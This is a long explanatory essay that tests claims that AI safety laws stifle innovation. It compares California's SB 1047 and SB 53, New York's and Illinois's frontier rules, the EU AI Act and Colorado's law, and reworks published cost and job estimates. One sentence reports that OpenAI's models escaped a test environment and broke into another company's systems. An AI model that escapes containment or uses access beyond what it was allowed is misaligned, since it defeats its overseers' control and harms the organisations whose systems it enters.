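# Does AI safety regulation stifle innovation? The evidence behind the claim

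## The claims, the laws they concern, and what makes a claim checkable

AI safety regulation requires people who build or use artificial intelligence to look for, disclose or reduce the harm it could do. Most of it is recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California's first law on the safety of the most capable models took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. The state laws mainly concern companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train very large general-purpose systems called frontier models.

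Trade associations, AI companies, think tanks and the White House have objected that such laws stifle innovation. The phrase covers several predictions that need different evidence: that the laws reduce jobs and growth, drive firms away, slow development, and leave the country less secure.

### What the critics have said

In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, put a dollar figure on the growth claim. He estimated that pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes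 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA gave no figure when it asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, which he later signed. It warned that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment". Forecasts of lost jobs tend to come from models in which the analyst assumes a loss and the model converts that loss into a number of jobs.

The best-known warning that firms would leave came from OpenAI in 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) paraphrases the company as telling the governor, Gavin Newsom, that signing a safety bill called SB 1047 risked making businesses flee the state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a milder prediction, made in December 2026 by CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, that inconsistent state rules could lead some services to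 withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Sam Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI might leave Europe was also about withdrawing a product, which is different from moving a headquarters.

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, wrote that SB 1047 was well-intentioned but would harm American innovation. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers a May 2026 discussion in which Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, spoke of "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation" at a critical time for the technology. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that fifty state regimes "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". A lead in AI is not the same as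 national security, and a claim that one leads to the other needs separate evidence.

Sacks, Huddleston and Schruers object to having many different rules at once. Schruers said he wanted "a harmonized national approach", and OpenAI in 2024 also asked for federal rules in place of state ones. Evidence that fifty regimes cost more than one national standard would not show that one standard costs more than no rule, but the slogan about stifling innovation does not distinguish between these two claims.

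### The frontier AI rules

A frontier AI rule is a law aimed at developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify these developers by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), training cost or revenue.

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the strictest of the American attempts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the text as it stood that June, before legislators amended it again. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with large fine-tuned versions of them. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause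 a "critical harm", such as a weapon producing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would have had to certify compliance. Fines ran up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million on that basis, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

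Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the blog thezvi reprints in full, he objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law a year later, with no ban on release and no audit requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes its approach as "very light-touch" and lists the concessions legislators made to opponents, including dropping audits that would have started in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The compute threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These "large frontier developers" must publish a framework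 explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). They choose what the framework contains, but they must follow it.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. A system card, the technical document that many labs already release, meets this requirement. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects whistleblowers. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance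 Frameworks* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in that class.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds and what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. New York shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and raises the penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers there must also register with a new state office, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement California dropped. Its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. Sources differ on when incident reporting begins in Illinois. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028, while The Paypers' *New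 York RAISE Act* gives January 2027 for both states.

Where a company has its headquarters matters little under these laws. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are available to users in the state. The same article reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Laws that cover very few developers today could therefore cover many more without being amended, although the heavier duties would still apply only to developers that reach $500 million in revenue.

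The EU AI Act covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter deals with "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do many different tasks. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These requirements are lighter for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Article 55 adds requirements for testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers more models.

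OpenAI has changed its position. It endorsed the Illinois law, and in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, after its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This is some evidence that the largest developers find the duties bearable. But it is little evidence about smaller ones, and an incumbent may favor a rule that its rivals would find harder to meet.

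### Colorado, and why it is a different kind of law

Colorado's SB 24-205 often comes up in the same arguments, but it was an automated-decision law, meaning one that covers the use of software to make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. It would have required makers and users of such systems to prevent discriminatory results, carry out impact assessments, run risk-management programmes and make disclosures to the state's attorney general. It never took effect. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* recounts that legislators first moved its start date from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the federal Justice Department joined on xAI's side, and a magistrate judge approved an agreement that suspended enforcement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent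 discrimination but keeps notices, explanations and human review for people who get an adverse decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* says the new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless xAI wins a further delay in court.

Evidence about Colorado's SB 24-205 is weak evidence about a frontier AI rule such as SB 53, because the two laws put duties on different organisations. Under SB 24-205, a Denver bank that bought a tool for scoring loan applications would have had to assess the tool, manage its risks and notify customers, as would every other lender, landlord and employer with a similar product. Under SB 53, the bank has no duties. The Colorado law's compliance cost (staff, documents, tests, audits and delay) would have grown with the number of organisations using AI, and the most likely harm was slower adoption. A frontier developer's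 cost grows roughly with the number of models it releases, and the harm to look for is later or fewer releases. Even if a study correctly found the Colorado law ruinous for small lenders, SB 53 could still be cheap to comply with. Nor would a low compliance cost for SB 53 show that the Colorado law was harmless.

The two kinds of law overlap somewhat. xAI, which trains large models, sued over the Colorado law, and both kinds involve a good deal of paperwork. But anyone applying a figure for Colorado's law to California's should first show that the two are comparable.

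| Law | Signed | In force | Standing in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | Dead | Brice |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force | National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration open since 10 November | Infobae |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Not yet in force | National Law Review |
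| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Act lets the Commission enforce from 2 August 2026 | The Act |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | Never | Replaced by SB 26-189, due 1 January 2027 | McDermott |

### Federal pre-emption

No federal statute overrides any of these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut off some broadband money to states whose laws his administration considers onerous. The White House released a blueprint for legislation in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would displace laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's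 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses that the order, the blueprint and the proposed statement are not statutes.

The closest thing to a federal pre-emption law is a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, is now rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own provisions, and her Republican co-author has not signed on, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Because no pre-emption law is in force, forecasts of what one would save cannot yet be tested.

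### What makes a claim checkable

A prediction about a law is checkable when it names a condition (which rule, in force where), an outcome that somebody counts, a date by which the outcome should appear, and a comparison, which is the level the outcome would have reached without the rule. Wagener's estimate has all four, although its condition has not been met and its comparison exists only in his model. Sacks's sentence has little more than a loose condition, since it gives no unit or deadline for "stifle."

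Such a claim can end in one of four ways. The examples are invented.

- Borne out. An economist predicts that once a state requires audits before release, new models will reach its users at least a month later than users next door, over the first year. The average gap turns out to be seven weeks.
- Not borne out. A chamber of commerce predicts that a tenth of a state's AI firms will move out within two years of a new law, against the usual 2%. Two years later, 2% have moved.
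- Condition not met. A lobbyist predicts that 5,000 jobs will go by 2027 if the governor signs a bill, and the governor vetoes it. Whatever employment does next, nobody learns whether the lobbyist was right.
- Too vague to test. A senator says that a law "sends a chilling signal to innovators".

"Condition not met" applies to every forecast about what SB 1047 or SB 24-205 would do once in force, so neither side can claim that its forecasts proved correct. The later passage of SB 53 does not test the forecasts about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks the ban on release and the audits that alarmed the earlier bill's opponents.

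A claim can be "not borne out" even if the rule did some harm. The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), an August count put AI-related venture capital for California's companies in 2026 at $366 billion, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That was SB 53's first year in force, so the total gives little support to forecasts that investment would leave the state. But if the state would have drawn $380 billion without the law, SB 53 cost it $14 billion of investment, and nobody could tell from the total. The AI boom is a confounder, another cause that affects the same outcome and can hide or imitate the effect of a rule. A slump in 2027 would mislead in the opposite direction if critics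 blamed the law for a fall caused by interest rates or disappointed investors.

The usual way to measure a rule's effect is to compare the firms it covers with similar firms it doesn't. This is hard for frontier AI rules because there are few developers, the laws cover models used in the jurisdiction wherever the developer is based, and a firm just under the threshold may differ from OpenAI in every way that matters. The laws are also recent. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener, the law's author, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had taken effect a month earlier. It can therefore be clear that a forecast of mass departures was wrong even while a cost of a few percent goes undetected. Some effects, such as the weeks engineers spend on documents or the start-up that never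 raises money, may not appear in any public count.

Supporters' claims have to pass the same test. The Assembly committee said in 2024 that SB 1047's requirements "are not onerous". It gave no cost figure and no comparison, and the bill never became law, so its claim is as untestable as OpenAI's warning about businesses leaving the state.

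## What compliance costs a developer

Governments usually estimate the cost of a new rule from the bottom up. An analyst lists the duties in the law, estimates the hours of work each one takes, multiplies the hours by a wage, and adds whatever the firm has to buy from outside. For an AI developer the sum is roughly:

annual cost = (staff hours × hourly wage) + outside services + audit fees + profit lost to delay

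To see how heavy that cost is, the analyst divides it by the firm's revenue or by its budget for training models. Part of the cost is fixed. A small company needs about as long as a large one to write a safety framework, while other work, such as handling incident reports, grows with the business. If F is the fixed cost in dollars, R is revenue, and v is the cost that comes with each extra dollar of revenue, then:

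burden = F ÷ R + v

The smaller R is, the larger the first term, which is why people complain that regulation favours big firms.

To illustrate with invented costs, suppose a frontier developer employs 30 people on its legal duties at $400,000 each, which comes to $12 million a year. It also pays outside testers and lawyers $5 million and an auditor $3 million. The total of $20 million is 4% of revenue for a firm at California's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for a firm with $40 billion. It is also 20% of the cost of a $100 million training run. For the same budget, a critic could therefore quote 20% of a training run and a supporter 0.05% of revenue, a 400-fold difference.

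Unlike paperwork, delay can cost large and small developers the same share of revenue. If a new model would add 5% to a developer's annual revenue, each week of delay costs the $40 billion firm about $38 million in sales, nearly twice its whole compliance budget, and costs the $500 million firm about $500,000. Lost profit would be smaller, and some customers would buy later. So a rule with very little paperwork can still be expensive for everyone if it holds up releases. SB 1047's requirement for an auditor's certificate could have delayed releases. SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission to release a model, so staff and outside services probably make up most of its cost.

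### The €31 billion estimate

The best-documented attempt to put real numbers into such a formula concerns the EU's draft AI Act of 2021, and specifically its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets a place at a school. The European Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to price them. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took as their unit an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They then costed five duties:

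- training data, €2,763
- documents and record-keeping, €4,390
- information for users, €3,627
- human oversight, €7,764
- robustness and accuracy, €10,733

The total is €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. It covers about 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour (about €11,000), a fifth of a full-time post (€12,800), security testing (€5,000) and extra data (€500).

Firms would do some of this work without a law, so the authors subtracted its cost as "business as usual". This lowered the 2025 cost by 36%, to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost. They based the 36% on assumptions rather than measurements. They assumed that a firm could avoid at most half the cost, ranked industries by how much data they use, and assumed that the others would gradually catch up with the IT industry.

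The five duties would cost the EU an estimated €347 million to €726 million in 2025. This figure is the cost per system multiplied by a forecast of the AI market, assuming that only 10% of systems would count as high-risk.

In July 2021 *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, by Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation (CDI), used the same study to reach its far larger number. It also predicted that compliance costs would cut AI investment by almost 20% and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Tech Monitor describes CDI as part of a pro-industry American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. That September the study team's reply, CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), said CDI had recombined the study's numbers in a misleading way.

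It is possible to check where the €31 billion came from by adding up the yearly EU figures in the original study for 2021 to 2025:

| What the sum includes | Lower market forecast | Higher market forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, no allowance for business as usual | €13.6bn | €31.3bn |
| All AI systems, with the allowance | €10.4bn | €24.2bn |
| High-risk systems only (10% by assumption), with the allowance | €1.0bn | €2.4bn |
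| The same systems, plus certification | No estimate | €4.4bn |

CDI's headline figure matches the top right-hand cell. It applies the full cost of the high-risk duties to every AI system in Europe, uses the higher market forecast, and subtracts nothing for work that firms already do.

CEPS is therefore right about the largest error. The draft applied these duties only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of the total. The 10% figure is an assumption, as Renda and colleagues acknowledged, but no plausible share is close to 100%. CEPS is also right, at least in principle, to discount for business as usual, but the size of the discount is uncertain.

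CDI also measured coverage by adding up whole sectors, such as education and health, and counted more than a third of the economy as high-risk. CEPS objected, again correctly, that the draft listed only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets in. A university that used AI to schedule its lecture halls would have had none of the high-risk duties.

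CEPS was wrong to present CDI's €400,000 figure for a small business as different from the study's own numbers. Renda and colleagues had given a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees, one product to certify and no existing quality management system (a set of documented internal procedures that an outside body can inspect). CEPS's reply guessed that CDI had added the study's top estimate of €330,000 for a new system to the €71,400 a year for running it, but Renda and colleagues had done that addition themselves.

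CDI did overstate what that number implies for a small firm, though. Mueller applied it to a business with a turnover of €10 million and said it would take about 40% of the firm's profits. Under the EU's definition, a small firm has fewer than 50 employees, and the study's range for a firm with 50 is €216,000 to €319,000. Most of that is a first-year cost. If the firm makes €1 million in profit, as the 40% implies, the €71,400 for later years would take about 7%. A firm that already had a quality management system would also pay much less in the first year.

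The study's figures for the two firm sizes also show the fixed-cost problem. At the high end, the firm with 100 employees pays about €4,000 per employee and the firm with 50 pays about €6,400. Based on the two totals, about €237,000 of the cost does not depend on size.

A separate dispute concerned whether CDI had counted quality management systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said his figure included them, while Commission staff said they had left them out of the official assessment because most companies making AI already had one. If Mueller meant the €31 billion, his claim doesn't fit the arithmetic, because the five duties alone add up to the whole sum. The €400,000 does include a quality management system. The Commission's reason for leaving the systems out is also weak, because Renda and colleagues expected smaller firms to be less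 likely to have one and thought the upfront cost could keep some of these firms out of the market.

CDI's weakest claim is its prediction that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. If every firm kept its AI budget fixed and used it to pay a 17% surcharge on all its AI systems, spending on the systems themselves would fall by about 15%. If the surcharge applied to a tenth of systems, the fall would be about 1.5%. Firms would have to react more strongly than that to produce a drop of almost 20%, and the press release gives no evidence that they would. Some of the companies Renda's team interviewed said they might avoid regulated products altogether, which supports the direction of the claim but not its size. CEPS's reply does not address the investment claim.

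The low estimates may still be too low. CEPS's reply cited the cost of the five duties but left out certification, which would have doubled the 2025 total to about €1.5 billion. Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. Doubling all the staff costs would raise the 17% to about 31%. The study also left out external legal advice and did not estimate the cost of waiting for a certificate before a product can go on sale. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) excluded start-ups that never find an investor and founders who move abroad, on the grounds that nobody could quantify them.

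*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*, by Haataja and Bryson, comments on both analyses. It concentrates on the cost to a single organisation and leaves the macroeconomics for later. That seems the better order, since estimating the cost per firm doesn't require forecasting the entire AI market.

Nobody can check either side's totals against events, because the condition behind both forecasts was not met. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but the EU adopted it only in 2024, so for most of the five years there was nothing to comply with. Large estimates of the Act's cost still circulate. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), written for an industry association, covers companies that make machines and medical devices, which are very different from frontier developers.

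### What is known about frontier rules

Applying the 17% to a frontier model would be a mistake. Renda and colleagues assumed that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, which is tolerable for an average across thousands of small systems. At that rate, a developer would pay $17 million on a $100 million model and $172 million on a $1 billion one. But a safety framework doesn't take ten times as long to write when the training run costs ten times as much. The study also came out before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models, and the duties in that chapter differ from those the study covered.

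*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, used a more suitable method. It estimated the total investment needed to build a general-purpose model and expressed compliance costs as a percentage of that investment. But it worked from Article 28b of a draft of the Act, and developers now have to follow Articles 53 and 55 of the final version. Anyone quoting its percentages should first check that the duties still match.

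In California, official fiscal analyses estimate what a bill will cost the state, so they leave out most of a developer's costs. SB 1047 would have passed some of the state's costs on to developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state office was to charge developers enough in fees to cover its running costs. Developers would also have had to review their safety protocols every year, file an annual certificate of compliance and put senior staff in charge. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years.

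SB 53 imposes fewer duties. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 listed nine subjects for a developer's safety protocol to cover, including testing methods, cybersecurity and the risks of using a model internally. The developer had to publish any significant change to the protocol within 30 days. For each new model, it could reuse earlier answers if its reasoning had not materially changed. Most of the effort under such a rule goes into the first version, so F should fall after the first year.

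Audits are easier to price roughly because certification bodies in other industries publish their fees. Renda and colleagues used rates of €300 to €400 an hour and estimated that auditing a new quality management system would cost €32,550 to €65,100, based on 21 to 42 days of work at €1,550 a day. A frontier developer would need more than that. As an illustration, ten times the upper number of days at three times the daily rate would cost just under €2 million. That is less than half a percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

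A shortage of auditors could matter more than their fees. Renda's team found that qualified certification bodies were already in very short supply and expected high prices in the early years. The California committee had a similar concern about SB 53 and delayed the start of its proposed audits to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Those audits were later dropped, so Illinois may provide the first actual figures on what it costs to audit compliance with an American frontier AI rule.

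Developers know their compliance costs far better than outsiders do, but their public positions are poor evidence of how large those costs are. We can't tell from OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 whether the bill's duties cost the company $2 million or $50 million a year.

### Whether the rules catch start-ups

Opponents of SB 1047 often warned that it would burden start-ups. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied by pointing to the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold. The committee was right about ordinary start-ups, which build products on top of someone else's model, because the bill gave them no duties as developers.

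SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a young company that had not yet earned anything would have had the same duties as Google if it had raised a few hundred million dollars and spent half of it on one training run.

The second was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. In the June 2024 text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations also became a developer. That is 30% of the main compute threshold, so if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. A start-up with that much to spend on fine-tuning is not small. However, the text set no minimum in dollars for this route, so the cost of reaching the threshold would have fallen as computing got cheaper, unless the state office raised the threshold. The committee's figure of $100 million was for the original model and could overstate what the company that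 fine-tuned it had spent.

SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold deals with the first problem by limiting the share of revenue that a fixed cost can take up. That share is highest for a firm that has only just crossed the threshold. For such a firm, the $20 million in the illustration would be 4% of revenue. The July 2025 draft set the threshold at $100 million, also to protect start-ups, and the same $20 million would have been 20% of revenue for a firm just above it.

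The lighter duties still apply to a start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold, but few can yet pay for a training run of that size. A firm that crosses the revenue threshold, growing from $499 million to $501 million, takes on the whole extra cost at once and might delay crossing if it could. Few firms seem likely to turn away revenue for this reason, since the cost halves as a share of revenue by the time a firm reaches $1 billion.

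The EU's chapter on general-purpose models has no revenue threshold, so there the concern about small developers has more force.

Start-ups that buy access to a frontier model could still bear some of the compliance cost through higher prices. If the developer with $40 billion in sales passed on its entire $20 million cost in proportion to sales, a start-up that spends $1 million a year on the model would pay another $500, which would hurt it far less than a delayed or cancelled model.

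### Whether firms already do the work

Supporters of frontier rules often make the opposite argument, that the duties cost next to nothing because developers perform them anyway. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 1047 partly on the ground that its risk assessments resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement". This is the business-as-usual allowance again, and in principle it is correct. A rule's cost is only the work it adds:

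added cost = total cost × (1 − share already done)

If the firm at the $500 million revenue threshold already does 60% of the $20 million in compliance work, the law costs it $8 million, or 1.6% of revenue.

It is hard to know how much of the required work developers already do. Their claims about their own practices are weak evidence, and the committee offered nothing stronger. Renda and colleagues put the share at no more than half in every industry, even though they were working for a regulator that wanted its law to look affordable. SB 1047 would also have required more than publishing a safety policy, such as an accredited auditor's certificate and fees to the state.

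Making this work compulsory would place some new burdens even on a developer that already does all of it. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that used to publish its safety policy as a blog post would want lawyers to read every line first. The company would also lose the freedom to drop a test when it was short of staff or behind a competitor, which would matter mainly to a company that would otherwise have stopped testing.

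If every developer already does everything the law requires and would continue without it, the law costs nearly nothing but also adds nearly nothing to safety. Any safety benefit has to come from firms that do less than the law requires or would later cut back, and those firms would face real costs. Supporters can reasonably argue that the cost is small for OpenAI and worth imposing on a less careful competitor, but they then need to estimate what the competitor would pay.

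## Studies that turn an assumed loss into jobs and GDP

To estimate how one firm's compliance costs would affect a state's jobs and output, an economist needs a model of how firms hire, trade and pay wages, and a number to put into it. Four organisations published such estimates in 2025, while Congress was debating whether to override state AI laws. Two are think tanks, the James Madison Institute and the Common Sense Institute. The other two, the US Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, are lobbies funded by their member companies.

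All four chose the size of the harm themselves. The rest was calculation:

result = assumed loss × response of the economy to each unit of loss

The assumed loss is the only part of these studies that relates to AI law, and the models would produce the same result if that loss had another cause. A figure such as 30,359 jobs is therefore only as reliable as the assumption behind it, however careful the modelling.

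### A 1% loss in Florida

*The $38 Billion Mistake*, a brief by Longe that the James Madison Institute published in June 2025, forecasts that "stringent AI regulations" would cost Florida $38 billion a year for a decade, along with about 54,000 jobs. Longe named no sponsor.

He also didn't say which regulations he meant. His example from Florida is a bill that would have required generative AI tools to disclose the origin of what they produce, and he counted rules in other states as well. One of his examples of the harm is a lawyer who can no longer use AI to research cases, but it is unclear how a disclosure requirement would prevent that research.

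Longe assumed that red tape would keep businesses from using AI well, making them 1% less efficient. He also assumed that individual workers would become less productive, with the largest losses among the highest earners. He called both assumptions conservative but gave no evidence for either, and he gave no figure for the workers' loss. He assigned high earners the largest losses because a financial analyst gets more out of AI than a truck driver does, which is sensible enough.

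Longe put these losses into OG-USA, an open-source overlapping-generations model of the American economy, and left the technical details to a blog post by the economist Richard W. Evans. The model contains households of different ages and earnings, which decide how much to work and save, and firms that employ them and use their savings as capital. When productivity falls, output falls and firms pay lower wages. People then work and save a little less, firms have less equipment, and output falls further. Longe multiplied the resulting percentages by the state's own GDP forecast to get dollars.

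In the model, GDP over 2026 to 2035 is on average 1.94% lower than it would otherwise have been, the capital stock 1.66% lower, employment 0.50% lower and wages 1.44% lower. A textbook rule of thumb gives capital a weight of one third in production and labour two thirds. By that rule, the smaller capital stock explains about 0.55 percentage points of the fall in GDP and lower employment about 0.33. The remaining drop of roughly 1.05 points is close to the 1% that Longe assumed. So a little over half of the $38 billion restates the assumption. The rest comes from the model amplifying it, which is valid if the assumption holds.

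Longe overstates his own results. He wrote of "losing 54,000 jobs every year" and said the fall in wages would compound. But the 54,000 is the average gap between employment with and without regulation. That gap shrinks from 64,100 jobs in 2026 to 47,500 in 2035. If Florida lost another 54,000 jobs every year, the gap would reach 540,000 by 2035. He projects wages 1.28% below their unregulated level in 2026 and 1.58% below it in 2035. A 1.4% loss that compounded for ten years would leave them about 13% below.

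A 1% loss does not look conservative when compared with how much AI is likely to add in total. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, expected in February 2026 that AI would leave American output 1% higher by 2036, as Fortune (2026) reported. AEI, another think tank, describes this as 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Longe assumes an efficiency loss as large as that entire ten-year gain and applies it at once, so Florida's GDP in the study's results is already 1.9% lower in 2026. For that to happen, the rules would have to take away productivity that firms had already gained from AI, as well as slow later gains.

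CBO may be far too cautious. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise American labour productivity by 15% over roughly ten years. If that is right, a 1% loss by 2035 would be a fifteenth of the gain, and heavy restrictions on using AI could conceivably cause it. Assuming the same loss in the first year is much harder to defend.

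### Colorado: from 328 jobs to 40,000

Unlike Longe, the Common Sense Institute (2025) studied a particular law, Colorado's SB 24-205, before it was due to take effect. The institute named no sponsor. It said it had mostly left out effects on consumers, so its results omit the benefit to, for example, a tenant whom a screening tool would otherwise have wrongly rejected.

The institute used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies that tracks what industries buy from each other and how they compete with firms elsewhere. Suppose a law raises a Denver bank's costs by 1%. The bank charges more or earns less, loses some customers to rivals outside Colorado, and hires fewer people. Its suppliers then lose business, and the people who would have had those jobs spend less in local restaurants. REMI estimates these effects year by year and adds them up.

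For its headline result, the institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors: finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services. From that assumption, REMI projected roughly 40,000 lost jobs and over $4 billion in lost GDP in 2030. The institute called 1% "highly conservative" and said it had chosen the figure out of caution, because there was little data, and to show that even a minimal burden could do significant damage. The last reason fairly describes the exercise, which estimates what a 1% rise in costs would do to Colorado but provides no evidence that the law would raise costs by that much.

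One percent of production costs is a lot of money, because those costs include wages, rent, drugs and electricity. A hospital that costs $1 billion a year to run would have to spend $10 million a year complying with the AI law. A law firm with costs of $5 million would spend $50,000. The institute applied the same percentage across each sector, although it noted elsewhere that the law had exceptions for small businesses.

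The same study contains a much smaller estimate for human resources. The institute started from what employers actually spend on HR technology and assumed that the law would raise that spending by 5% to 10%, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million a year across the state. Using the higher figure in REMI, the institute estimated a loss of 1,290 jobs in 2026 and 1,480 in 2030.

These numbers give a rough dollar value for the headline assumption. If $99.4 million in costs leads to 1,480 lost jobs, 40,000 lost jobs correspond to costs of about $2.7 billion a year. The same calculation for GDP gives about $2.3 billion. These figures are approximate because the effect of costs in REMI differs between industries, but the six-sector run seems to be based on compliance costs around 25 times as large as those in the HR run. Some of that gap is reasonable, since the law also covered loans, tenancies, insurance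 and medical care, but the institute offered no evidence that the costs should be 25 times as large.

The institute justified the 10% in its HR estimate by citing a 2023 study in which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock suggested that around 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models. But the share of a job that AI could affect has no obvious connection with how much a law raises an employer's software bill. The HR estimate is still better than the headline estimate, because an employer could compare it with its own accounts.

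The six-sector results contain no information about the law, because the institute assumed the same 1% cost increase in every sector. Yet the institute found healthcare "most at risk" and said this made sense partly because hospitals make so many decisions that the law would cover. Healthcare lost the most jobs, over 13,300 in 2030, because of its size and its links to the rest of the economy. The result would have been the same if the institute had assumed that a new tax, rather than the law, raised healthcare costs by 1%.

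In the model, the insurance sector's output rose slightly in 2026 before it fell, and the institute suggested that companies would be buying more insurance to comply with the law. But the policy variable it describes putting into REMI was a rise in production costs, not a rise in demand for insurance. Other compliance spending also creates demand. If a bank pays a Denver lawyer to assess its lending software, the bank's cost is the lawyer's income. The institute described no entry for such income, so it probably overstated the net loss of jobs, even if the 1% figure was right.

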